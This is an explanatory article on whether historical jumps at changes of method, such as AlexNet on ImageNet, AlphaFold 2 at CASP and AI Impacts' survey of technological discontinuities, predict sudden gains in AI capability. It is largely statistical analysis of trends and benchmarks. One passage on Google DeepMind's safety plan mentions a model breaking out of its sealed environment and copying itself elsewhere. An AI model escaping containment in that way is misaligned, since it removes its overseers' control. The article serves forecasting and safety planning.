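# What past jumps at changes of method imply about sudden gains in AI capability

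## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

In 2012 a program from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest, a yearly test in which computers name the objects in photographs. It got 16.4% of the pictures wrong. The runner-up did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, which got 25.8% wrong.

The winner, now called AlexNet, was a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with millions of internal numbers that a computer adjusts by working through examples. Earlier winners had relied on hand-designed procedures for describing images. Something similar happened in the board game Go in 2016. Should forecasters take such cases as grounds to expect that future AI will also improve in sudden jumps, perhaps in abilities that matter much more than naming objects in photographs? Or did the scores jump for reasons that have little to do with how ability itself grows?

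### Benchmarks, error rates and records

A benchmark is a fixed task with a fixed scoring method, used to compare different systems. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the ImageNet contest, in which every team received the same training photographs, about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. The teams then labelled further photographs whose correct labels the organisers kept to themselves. The categories changed somewhat between 2010 and 2012, but the amount of data stayed about the same, so the organisers treat the yearly results as comparable.

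The error rate is the share of test items that a system gets wrong. ImageNet's version has a twist, because each photograph carries only one official label but may show several things. If the label is "strawberry" and the picture also contains an apple, a program that answers "apple" has hardly made a mistake. So the organisers allowed five guesses per picture. Write $d_{ij}=0$ if guess $j$ on image $i$ matches the label and $d_{ij}=1$ if it does not. Over $N$ test images, the "top-5" error is

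$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j} d_{ij},$$

which counts a picture as an error only when all five guesses fail. The organisers also tried a stricter rule (one guess) and a softer one (smaller penalties for near misses), found that all three put the teams in the same order, and kept the simplest. That is a fine reason for running a contest this way. It is less reassuring for the present question, since two rules can agree on who came first and still disagree about how far ahead the winner was, and a claim about a jump is a claim about distance.

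A state-of-the-art record, or simply a record, is the best score so far on a benchmark. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study of recent trends by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a strict version in which a model joins the series only if it beats every earlier model on the day of its release. A chart of records is therefore a staircase that stays flat between releases and never goes down, so every advance looks like a step, even in a field that is improving gradually. Each step also depends on a single entrant. In 2012 the other five teams in the ImageNet classification contest all had error rates above 26%, so most of the field had not improved when the record fell by more than nine points.

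Benchmarks also become less useful as systems improve. A trained person makes errors on about 5% of the ImageNet pictures, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). In 2015 the winning entry made fewer errors than that, and the organisers retired the classification contest in 2017, when the winner's error was 2.25%. The results cover less than a decade, including two years before the famous drop in error.

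### Hand-built methods, learned methods and the crossover

The winner in 2010, a team from NEC Labs America and two universities, started from SIFT and a similar procedure. SIFT is a procedure a researcher devised to turn the patch of image around a point into a list of numbers, which mostly describe the direction of edges. Further stages combined these lists into a summary of the picture, and a classifier learned from the training photographs which summaries go with which label. "Hand-built" here means that people decided beforehand what in a picture was worth noticing, even though the method learned how to assign the labels.

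The Toronto network took in the raw red, green and blue values of the pixels. It had about 60 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. Training starts with random values for these parameters. For each example, the computer works backwards from the network's answer and changes every parameter slightly, in whichever direction would have made the right label more likely. After enough examples, the network has learned features for telling a ferry from a fire engine that nobody wrote by hand. This takes a lot of data and computing power. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute the change of method to the availability of both, since large numbers of labelled images and graphics chips to process them finally let researchers train on the pictures directly.

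A method crossover is the point at which a new kind of method overtakes the old one on the same task. On ImageNet, this happened in 2012. Most teams had switched to the kind of network the Toronto team used a year later, and nearly all had by 2014.

A crossover and a jump in the score need not coincide, although they did in this case. AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, included the capacity of transatlantic cables in its collection of technological histories, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, later extended). Engineers switched from copper to optical fibre around 1980, yet the group found no point between 1956 and 2018 at which total transatlantic bandwidth was more than ten years ahead of its earlier trend.

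### Four readings of a jump

Suppose that the record on some benchmark does leap. At least four things may have happened, and one case can involve several of them.

The systems may really have become much more able all at once. Nuclear weapons are the standard example of such a jump outside AI. AI Impacts estimates that they raised the energy released per unit weight of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and it is hard to think of a sensible scale on which that is a small step. But the jump was in that one quantity, and AI Impacts found no clear sign that the first bombs released more energy per dollar than ordinary explosives, though it calls its evidence on cost weak.

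Alternatively, the ability rose smoothly and the scoring scale turned the rise into a step. If a test has a pass mark of 50 and four successive systems have underlying marks of 44, 47, 49 and 51, a table that lists only passes and failures will show three failures and then a success, and the last system will look like a breakthrough. In the general form given by *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the underlying score is $z_s = a\log s + b$, where $s$ is the scale of the model, and the benchmark reports 1 if $z_s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The reported score jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, while $z_s$ rises smoothly through it.

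Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many of the abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger language models looked sudden only because of how they were scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) outlines the dispute. Some jumps remain when a continuous measure replaces an all-or-nothing one. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models that learned addition still fell into separate clusters of good and bad performers after this change. A jump produced by a pass mark can also matter, because the pass mark may be what people care about, as with code that is of little use unless it runs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concedes this point, although it expects smooth progress on the whole.

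Another possible cause of a jump is that somebody spends far more than anyone had before on hardware, data or staff, and so makes progress all at once that would otherwise have come gradually. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) presented AlphaGo, a Go program that used new ideas. Its largest version also ran on much more hardware than any earlier Go program. A jump with this cause can happen again only where people could still spend far more than they do.

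Finally, the new method may have been improving for years while few people were looking, and appear in the record only when it takes first place. Neural networks are a good example, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts. By the mid-1990s banks were processing cheques with networks designed by Yann LeCun, then at Bell Labs, and at one time these networks read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters. The Toronto network of 2012 belonged to the same family and had eight layers and 60 million parameters, so the design had changed little while the size had grown a thousandfold. The ImageNet chart begins in 2010, too late to show this earlier history.

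The 2012 result can be read in more than one way. The Toronto group used an old, unfashionable design, but trained it on a pair of graphics cards, made for video games, that were hundreds of times faster for this than an ordinary processor. Whether to attribute the result to spending is partly a matter of taste, because the sum of money was small but the increase in compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system, was very large.

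Sorting past jumps by their cause helps with forecasting. If a change of method brought a real leap, the next change might bring another, in something broader than image recognition, and the old trend would have given no hint of the date. If the jump came from the scale used to measure progress, a finer measure would have shown it approaching. If it came from a larger budget, forecasters can watch budgets, and if the method had been improving unnoticed, they can watch the methods that are currently losing. Under three of these four explanations, somebody who looked in the right place could have seen the jump coming. It is harder to know the right place beforehand. In 2011, plenty of people in computer vision knew about neural networks and thought them a dead end.

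### Level jumps and changes of slope

Breaks also differ in what happens after them, as a graph of a score over time can show. A solid line starts at zero and climbs two points a year, reaching 20 in year ten, when the break occurs. A dashed line continues at the same rate past year ten to show where the score would have gone without the break.

Now something changes in year ten. In a level jump, the solid line breaks off at 20, restarts at 30, and keeps climbing two points a year, staying ten points above the dashed line. In a change of slope, the line bends at 20 without a gap, then climbs at, say, six points a year.

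| | Year 10 | Year 12.5 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend (dashes) | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Level jump | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Change of slope | 20 | 35 | 50 |

The level jump puts the score five years ahead of the old trend, and the lead stays at five years. The change of slope gives no lead at first, but the score is two years ahead of the old trend after one year and ten years ahead after five. The jump gets the news coverage, but the change of slope matters more in the long run.

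Statisticians write both in one equation, which *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* sets out for series with an interruption at a known time $T$:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t-T) D_t + \varepsilon_t .$$

Here $Y_t$ is the score at time $t$, $\beta_0$ the starting value, $\beta_1$ the yearly gain before the interruption, and $\varepsilon_t$ the noise. $D_t$ is 0 before the interruption and 1 after it, so $\beta_2$ is the size of the level jump and $\beta_3$ the change in slope. In the sketch, $\beta_1$ is 2. The jump has $\beta_2=10$ and $\beta_3=0$, and the bend has $\beta_2=0$ and $\beta_3=4$. A trend break is a case in which a statistical test shows that at least one of $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ differs from zero.

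A change of method often brings both a one-time jump and a faster trend afterward. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, set an airspeed record that AI Impacts counts as 19 years early. The record then rose by about 129 miles per hour a year, up from 16. Reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, seem to have had a similar effect in AI. They arrived in September 2024, and on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined, they brought a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, Epoch AI estimates that progress since then has been 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training.

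### What depends on the answer

AI Impacts began collecting its histories because a sudden jump in AI could leave people with little warning. If advanced AI arrives through a large discontinuity, meaning a single advance that delivers what would have taken many years at the earlier rate, the group thinks it is more likely to come sooner than predicted, surprise people and shift power on a large scale. Researchers would then have less reason to ask when present trends will reach human level, and more reason to ask how to prepare for an arrival those trends don't predict. Arguments about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it, raise the same worry, although a takeoff can be fast without containing any jump. The blog Astral Codex Ten makes this point by comparing it to the slope of Mount Everest.

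The answer also affects whether anyone can plan by extrapolating trends. Google DeepMind's safety plan for artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people across most mental work, relies on this kind of planning. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability will grow fairly smoothly with compute, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. Progress per calendar year could still accelerate sharply if the inputs did. If the assumption holds, the company can predict roughly which dangerous abilities are coming and build defences first. For example, it could strengthen the sealed environments in which models run before any model can break out and copy itself elsewhere.

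DeepMind's plan can tolerate sudden gains if they are rare, if each stays within a narrow skill, and if none takes a model from incapable to reliable in one step. By that standard, a jump like ImageNet's, on one task, would be an inconvenience. But if a change of paradigm were large enough to bring a new set of problems and a different rate of progress, DeepMind's researchers say they would have to rethink the approach from the start. A method crossover in general AI would be the obvious candidate for such a change.

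## Measuring a discontinuity in years of progress

The ImageNet record improved by more than nine points in 2012, and the best predictions of the hardest protein shapes improved by about nineteen points out of a hundred between 2018 and 2020. Those figures don't show which field moved more suddenly, because a point means something different in each. AI Impacts instead measures an advance by how many years the field would have needed to get that far at its earlier pace. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the group did this for technologies ranging from ships to chess programs.

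### From records to years

The researchers begin with a list of dated records. If a source gives a range for a record, they enter the figure they are confident of. If they know only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, they date it to 2015.

For every new record, they then decide by eye whether the trend up to that point was a straight line or an exponential, which grows by the same percentage every year and looks straight on a logarithmic scale. A series that doesn't bend upward gets a straight line, and doubtful cases get an exponential. They also choose where the trend begins. If a field was flat until 1967 and steep afterwards, they judge a record from 1992 by the pace since 1967. They keep the old trend after a single jump, but after two in a row they start a new, faster one and judge the third record by it.

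The yearly rate is the average gain between the first and last records of the chosen stretch. Call these $y_0$ and $y_1$, with dates $t_0$ and $t_1$, and let the new record be $y_2$ at $t_2$. Then

$$r = \frac{y_1-y_0}{t_1-t_0}, \qquad D = \frac{y_2-y_1}{r} - (t_2-t_1).$$

The fraction in $D$ converts the latest advance into years of progress at the old rate, and the last term subtracts the years that passed. Extending the old trend to $t_2$ and dividing the new record's excess over it by the yearly gain gives the same answer. In the group's example, the record stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The old trend would have brought it to 610, so the excess is 190 and the discontinuity is 190/2 = 95 years.

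Because of the subtraction, a field that set no records for a century and then made up the century's expected progress in a day would score zero, even though people who lived through that day might well call the change sudden.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress and large if it equals at least a hundred. It doesn't measure a record with fewer than two predecessors. For example, in 2011 ImageNet added a task in which programs also had to locate the object in the picture. AlexNet cut the best error on that task from 42.5% to 34.2% in 2012, but there was only one earlier result, so there is no trend from which to calculate years of progress.

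A large $D$ can also come from a messy series, where no trend line through the earlier records is very reliable. A researcher at AI Impacts therefore judges whether each discontinuity clearly departs from an established trend, and the group calls it robust if it does. In the history of the longest bridge spans, AI Impacts (2015) measured eight jumps of more than ten years, and five of them remained after slight changes to the extrapolated trend. Counts of robust discontinuities depend on the researcher's judgement and have no significance level.

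### ImageNet in 2012

Russakovsky and colleagues report a winning top-5 error of 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. The raw error rate fell by 2.4 points in the year before AlexNet and by 9.4 points in AlexNet's year. At the earlier rate, the second drop would have taken $9.4/2.4 = 3.9$ years. It took one year, so the discontinuity was 2.9 years of progress.

Raw error is a poor measure to extrapolate in a straight line, however, because at 2.4 points a year it reaches zero around 2022 and then goes negative. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also points out that cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. So the group repeated the calculation on two other scales. The base-2 logarithm of the error tracks how many times it has halved. The inverse, $100/\text{error}$ when the error is in per cent,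 is the average number of pictures a program classifies per mistake.

| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain to 2011 | Gain to 2012 | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Log (base 2) of error | 4.82 | 4.69 | 4.04 | 0.128 | 0.654 | 4.1 |
| Pictures per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 |

These round to the 3, 4 and 6 years that the group reports. The Toronto team also submitted a version trained on extra pictures, which got 15.3% wrong, a jump of 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years. For both entries, this famous jump in AI amounts to less than ten years of progress on every scale.

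This result is weak evidence against the jump, because even a program that made no mistakes in 2012 would have scored only $25.8/2.4 - 1 = 9.75$ years on raw error, which is below the threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

The bigger weakness is the trend, which rests on two points. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so they can't show scatter or curvature. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". This hardly affects the forecast. Extending the trend by one year predicts 23.4% on the raw scale, 23.6% on the logarithm and 23.8% on the inverse, and the actual record beat all three by about seven points. The ambiguity matters when we divide by the yearly gain to get years of progress, because that gain is small and depends on a single result.

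Four teams entered in 2011. If the winner, from Xerox Research Centre Europe, had scored 27.2% instead of 25.8%, the 2012 record would have been a ten-year discontinuity on raw error. On the inverse scale, 26.6% would have been enough. If the Xerox team had not entered, the best 2011 result would have been 31.0%, worse than the year before. The yearly gain in the record would then have been zero, and the discontinuity could not have been expressed in years. Using the Xerox team's own progress as the trend makes the discontinuity much smaller. Its error fell from 33.6% to 25.8% that year, a gain of 7.8 points, and at that pace AlexNet was a couple of months early.

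The organisers also replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories between 2010 and 2011, and another 90 before 2012. Such changes matter little in a series that falls from 28% to 7%, but they could matter a lot when the whole trend is a gain of 2.4 points.

None of this casts doubt on AlexNet's lead over its rivals. Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the test pictures thousands of times to measure the effect of chance, and got 99.9% intervals for the error rate of 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up. The 2012 step was certainly large in percentage points, about four times the only earlier step in the series. But two steps are too few to show that jumps this large are rare, or whether this one was worth more or less than ten years of progress.

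### A jump, or the start of a faster line?

The records after 2012 are more useful than those before it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* reports that the 2015 winner, a much deeper network called ResNet, had an error of 3.57%.

| Year | Winning error (%) | Fall in points | Halvings during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.8 | 2.4 | 0.13 |
| 2012 | 16.4 | 9.4 | 0.65 |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 4.7 | 0.49 |
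| 2014 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| 2015 | 3.57 | 3.1 | 0.91 |

Measured in percentage points, the error rate seems to drop suddenly in 2012 and then fall faster than before. It fell by 4.3 points a year from 2012 to 2015, compared with 2.4 points a year before 2012. Extending the 2012–2015 trend back to 2011 gives an error of 20.7%, about five points lower than the actual record, and that gap is the size of the jump.

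Measured in halvings of the error rate, AlexNet's win in 2012 was the start of a faster trend, not a jump. The error rate fell by 0.65 halvings that year, slightly less than the average of 0.73 a year from 2012 to 2015. Extending the 2012 to 2015 trend back to 2011 gives an error rate of 27.3%, slightly worse than the actual 25.8%.

The logarithm is the better scale because the straight-line trend in points would have gone below zero in 2016. The finding doesn't depend too heavily on the two-point trend. If the true pace before 2012 had been three times what the 2010 and 2011 results suggest, the later pace would still have been nearly double that. We can't tell from the series why the slope changed. Twenty-four teams entered in 2013, more than in the previous three contests combined, and 36 entered in 2014. A better method drew in more people, who would have sped up progress to some degree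 with any method.

The faster trend didn't last either. The error fell from 3.57% in 2015 to 2.25% in 2017, or 0.33 halvings a year, which is less than half the earlier pace but still above the pace before AlexNet. By then there was little error left to remove. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports a median accuracy of 81% for five people who tried the task without training. The record passed that level with AlexNet in 2012 and passed a trained person's level in 2015, so it crossed this range of human performance in three years.

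### Chess as a comparison

It would be easier to weigh 3 to 6 years with a longer record for comparison, and computer chess has one. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another over thousands of games and publishes their ratings on the Elo scale. On that scale the difference $d$ between two ratings fixes the expected share of the points,

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

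so equal players expect half each, and a player 120 points ahead expects about two thirds.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* used the best program on the Swedish list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. Assuming a straight-line trend, it found no discontinuity equal to ten or more years of progress. The period includes 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but the Swedish list rates programs on standard hardware, and its trend continued much as before.

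The only year that stood out was 2008, at four years ahead of trend. The program Rybka 3 took over the top of the list at the same time as the association moved some of its programs from a 1.2 GHz machine to a 2.4 GHz one with eight times the memory. Other rating lists, which kept their hardware the same, also jumped when Rybka 3 arrived, so the program accounts for part of the jump. The new machine seems to account for the rest, because the average program on the Swedish list gained about 120 points at the time, roughly the difference between the Swedish jump and the jump on the other lists.

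In chess, a strong new program and a hardware upgrade in the same year were therefore worth four years of progress. ImageNet's jump of 3 to 6 years was not unusually large by comparison. But the chess record covers 24 years of unusually regular progress, enough to show that a four-year jump was exceptional for that field. The ImageNet contest was only two years old, so we can't tell how exceptional AlexNet's jump was for image recognition.

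### Protein structures up to AlphaFold 2

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, and each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Working out the shape in a laboratory can take years. Since 1994 a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested whether computers can predict it from the chain's sequence. Every two years the organisers release sequences whose structures are not yet public, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory structures. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won by a very large margin. Of the crossovers in AI, this is probably the strongest candidate for a real jump in ability.

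The main score, GDT_TS, is the average of four percentages: the shares of amino acids in the predicted structure that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their positions in the experimental structure when the two are superimposed. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who served as assessors in 2020, put a roughly random model at 20, a model with the right overall shape at 50, and one as good as an experimental structure above 95. They also describe the years from 2002 to 2016 as close to a standstill.

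The hardest targets are proteins with no known relative whose structure a program could copy. On these, according to CASP, the average score of the best models rose from 52.9 in 2016 to 65.7 in 2018, or 6.4 points a year. In 2020 the organisers' trend line for the best models ended at about 85 for difficult targets. That is a gain of about 19 points in 2 years, which would have taken 3 years at the earlier rate, so AlphaFold 2 would be one year early. This estimate is rough because it compares an average with the end of a trend line, and the earlier trend again has only two points.

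*Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* reports a longer series on a related measure, the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and exceeds 0.5 when a model has the right overall fold. The best models for the hardest targets averaged 0.38 in 2006, 0.47 in 2014, 0.56 in 2016 and 0.65 in 2018. In 2020 the average was 0.84 for AlphaFold 2 and 0.69 without it. Applying AI Impacts' rules to these scores produces a strange ranking.

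| Round | Score | Earlier trend | Earlier gain per year | Latest step | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.56 | 2006–2014 | 0.011 | 0.09 | 6.0 |
| 2018 | 0.65 | 2006–2016 | 0.018 | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| 2020 | 0.84 | 2014–2018 | 0.045 | 0.19 | 2.2 |

The step in 2020 was twice the size of the others but counts as the fewest years of progress. After two fast rounds in a row, the researchers would judge the third by the new, faster trend, and AlphaFold 2 came in the third round. The 2016 advance, which came from better statistics for spotting which parts of a protein touch one another, looks like the biggest because it followed the slowest years.

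There is some independent support for a figure near two. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a researcher who competed in 2018, wrote *AlphaFold @ CASP13* just after DeepMind's first AlphaFold won that round. He estimated that the field had made about 1.8 rounds' worth of progress in one, which converts to a discontinuity of 1.6 years, though he advised taking the unit with "a mountainful of salt". He also suggested that the mean score might reach about 85 in two more rounds, in 2022, if the trend held. AlphaFold 2 reached roughly that level on difficult targets in 2020, two years early. AlQuraishi saw no real reason to expect the trend to hold without new ideas, so a more cautious forecast would have missed by more.

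The figure of 2.2 depends on a straight-line trend, which is doubtful here for the same reason as on ImageNet. A score that cannot exceed 1 should get harder to raise as it approaches 1. One can instead measure the shortfall from 1 and take its logarithm or its inverse, as AI Impacts did with image errors. One can also begin the trend in 2006 and ignore the rule about a new pace. These changes give the following results for AlphaFold 2.

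| Scale | Trend from 2014 | Trend from 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| TM-score | 2.2 years | 6.4 years |
| Log of shortfall | 5.5 years | 14.4 years |
| Inverse of shortfall | 12.0 years | 30.7 years |

The data don't show which row is right. The scores for 2014, 2016 and 2018 rise by exactly 0.09 each time, so a straight line fits them perfectly, but many curves fit three points nearly as well. The choice of column matters less if one accepts the group's rule, which selects the first, but the answer still ranges from 2 to 12 years, which includes the threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

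On the easier targets, which are proteins with known relatives, the average TM-score was 0.80 in 2006, 0.82 in 2014, 0.81 in 2016 and 0.83 in 2018. AlphaFold 2 scored 0.93 in 2020. The earlier gain of 0.03 in twelve years is 0.0025 a year, so a gain of 0.10 is 40 years of progress, 38 of them ahead of schedule. Because the scores are rounded, the true number of years ahead of schedule could be anywhere from about 25 to 64, which is still well above ten. But CASP, which adjusts for the difficulty of each target, reports that accuracy on proteins with known relatives improved twice as much from 2014 to 2018 as it had from 2004 to 2014. Measured against a trend that steep, the jump would be far fewer than 38 years ahead of schedule.

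In the same contest, AlphaFold 2 was several decades ahead of the earlier trend on the easy half of the proteins and a couple of years ahead on the hard half. Its predictions were better on the easy half, but the difference in years comes from the earlier rates of progress. Scores on the easy half had barely been rising, at least on this measure, while scores on the hard half had been improving quickly for four years.

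The advance in 2020 was real, however many years of progress it represents. It can't have come from an easier set of proteins, because the hard targets of 2020 tended to have fewer known relatives than those of 2018, which makes prediction harder. Average difficulty had also barely changed over the three rounds up to 2018 (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). In 2020 another group beat AlphaFold 2 on only four of 96 targets, and about two thirds of the best models located the protein's backbone as accurately as experiment (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*).

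A test outside the scoring system also shows that AlphaFold 2's improvement was not only an effect of the scoring scale. Lupas and colleagues had X-ray data for a protein from a microbe's membrane but had failed for almost ten years to work out its structure. They solved it readily when they used AlphaFold 2's prediction as a starting point. The other teams' models had the right general shape but too many local errors to be of much help.

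Other groups were improving too. The automatic prediction servers of 2020, which did not include AlphaFold 2, were about as good as the best of all entrants in 2018, and other groups had passed the first AlphaFold. DeepMind's lead over them was a jump on top of a rising trend. We can't tell from single proteins whether the trend also became steeper after 2020, because there was so little left to improve. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, the organisers' overview of the 2024 round, treats single-protein prediction as largely solved since 2020.

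### Where the unit goes wrong

Dividing the size of a jump by the earlier yearly gain makes sense if the question is whether the jump would have surprised someone extending the trend. But it makes fields hard to compare, because a field that is already moving fast needs a much larger jump to reach the same number of years.

A jump measured in years of progress is very hard to detect when a field is improving fast and its benchmark has a ceiling, and the fields people most want to watch for jumps are the ones improving fastest. On the hardest proteins, a program that predicted every structure perfectly in 2020 would have counted as a discontinuity of only 5.8 years, measured against a straight-line trend from 2014. A ten-year discontinuity would have needed a TM-score of 1.19, on a scale that stops at 1. ImageNet had the same problem after 2012, even on the logarithmic scale. At the pace of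 2012 to 2015, a ten-year discontinuity in 2016 would have required 11 years of progress in one year, which means cutting the error about 270-fold. That would have left 13 mistakes on the 100,000 test pictures, compared with about 5,000 for a trained person.

The opposite problem arises when there was no earlier progress to measure a jump against. Before 2020 no team had predicted any of the hardest targets to roughly experimental accuracy, which *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* sets at a TM-score of 0.914. AlphaFold 2 did so for more than a third of them. Because the number of hard targets predicted this accurately had not grown in earlier years, the jump can't be expressed as a finite number of years of progress. Biologists who need a reliable structure may well care more about this count than about average accuracy, even though its threshold probably exaggerates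 the jump.

AI Impacts' definition also looks only for a single advance, a limit that matters more for method crossovers than for bridges. From 2014 to 2020 the score on the hardest proteins rose by 0.37. That would have taken 33 years at the pace of 2006 to 2014, but it took six, so the field finished 27 years ahead of its old trend. Yet under the group's rules, with a straight-line trend, none of the three rounds in that period reaches ten years, because each round raises the pace used to judge later ones. ImageNet looks much the same on the logarithmic scale, where the 2015 record was about 18 years ahead of the pace before AlexNet.

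Neither total is fully reliable. The ImageNet total relies on the two-point trend, and the protein total uses some of the slowest years in the contest's history as its baseline. A baseline from the 1990s, when scores were rising quickly from a very low start, would give a smaller figure. But the totals describe what happened to these fields better than the single steps do. In protein prediction, the change of methods ran over at least three rounds, with better statistics in 2016, neural networks across the leading teams in 2018 and a redesigned network in 2020. Each round could have fallen short of a ten-year discontinuity, even though the field made as much progress over the whole change as would have taken a generation at its old pace.

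## How often technologies have jumped

The ImageNet contest was too short to show whether a jump like AlexNet's is unusual, but the history of technology is much longer. AI Impacts examined 38 historical trends, from the height of buildings to the highest temperature at which a material superconducts (loses all electrical resistance). *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarizes the results.

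AI Impacts expects its sample to lean heavily towards large jumps because of how its researchers chose the trends. They asked on Facebook and Quora for examples of abrupt progress, searched Google Images for graphs with sudden rises, and offered a reward for strong historical examples, which Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* put at $50 to $500 each. They collected about ninety suggestions and had not finished with around fifty of them by late 2019. For the rest, they looked for measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data.

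### Ten events

The group found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, 39 of them equal to at least a hundred. Most of these came in trends so irregular that a departure from them means little. Only 14 of the hundred-year jumps passed the researchers' test of a clear break from an established trend. Ten events produced all 14, because one event can cause jumps in several trends.

| Year | Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
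|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1858 | SS Great Eastern | Size of ships | about 400 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
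| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| 1987 | The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

Grace thought more checking might change one or two entries in this list, and would be surprised if it changed more than three.

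### A rate per year and a share of progress

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contain at least one of these large, clear jumps. Grace also reports that, on average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any one year, yet about 14% of its progress came from these jumps.

The two figures differ because a large jump takes little time but accounts for much of the progress. The record temperature for superconductivity rose from 4.2 kelvin in 1911 to about 125 kelvin in 1988. About half of that rise came from a single discovery in 1987, which took the record from around 30 kelvin, where it had stood in 1986, to above 90.

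A made-up trend that gains one unit a year for a thousand years, plus 163 units in a single jump, reproduces both of Grace's averages. It has one jump in a thousand years, or 0.1% a year, and the jump accounts for 163 of the 1,163 units gained, or 14%. The real averages are messier because the trends differ so much in length. When AI Impacts pools all the years instead of averaging trend by trend, it gets only about 0.02% a year, largely because some series include thousands of years with hardly any records.

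Over a decade, the yearly figure gives $1-0.999^{10}$, or about a 1% chance that a given measure of AI makes a century-sized jump by the end of 2036. The 14% figure is about how AI would cross a particular threshold chosen in advance, such as being able to do a researcher's job. If AI is like the trends in the sample and reaches that threshold, there is about a 14% chance that it does so in the middle of a large jump, no matter when it gets there.

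Whether the chance of a jump depends on time or on progress matters more when progress is fast. Suppose AI covers in ten years the ground that an ordinary technology covers in a hundred. If the chance depends on time, at 0.1% a year, the chance of a jump in that decade is still about 1%. If it depends on progress, the decade counts as a hundred ordinary years, and the chance is $1-0.999^{100}$, or 9.5%.

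The historical record doesn't show which conversion is right. Most of the jumps came after 1800, when technology was moving faster, but people also kept better records then. The rate has not obviously gone up since 1800, and seven of the nine clear breaks after 1900 had happened by 1960. Grace lists how the speed of progress affects the chance of a jump as an open question.

The faster a field moves, the larger a jump must be to equal a given number of years of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a century-sized jump would be 1,400 points. A far smaller jump could still be a great shock, so the absence of century-sized jumps in AI is little reassurance.

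### Where the jumps clustered

AI Impacts sorted its trends by what they measure. A "feature" is a good quality that is not the technology's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. A performance measure comes close to that purpose, such as how much cotton one person can clean in a day with a cotton gin.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps of ten years or more | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
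| Feature of a product | 16 | 73 | 4.6 |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Performance of a product | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Everything else | 8 | 5 | 0.6 |

The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because four of the trends in the sample track the height of structures in slightly different ways, so the same pyramid or tower can count several times. It is still large. One natural explanation, which Grace raises as a question, is that trends may jump less when many people are working directly to push them up. Altitude records, for instance, may have been largely a by-product of other aims, so a gun built to shell a distant city could far exceed the old record, whereas the whole purpose of a cotton gin was to clean cotton quickly.

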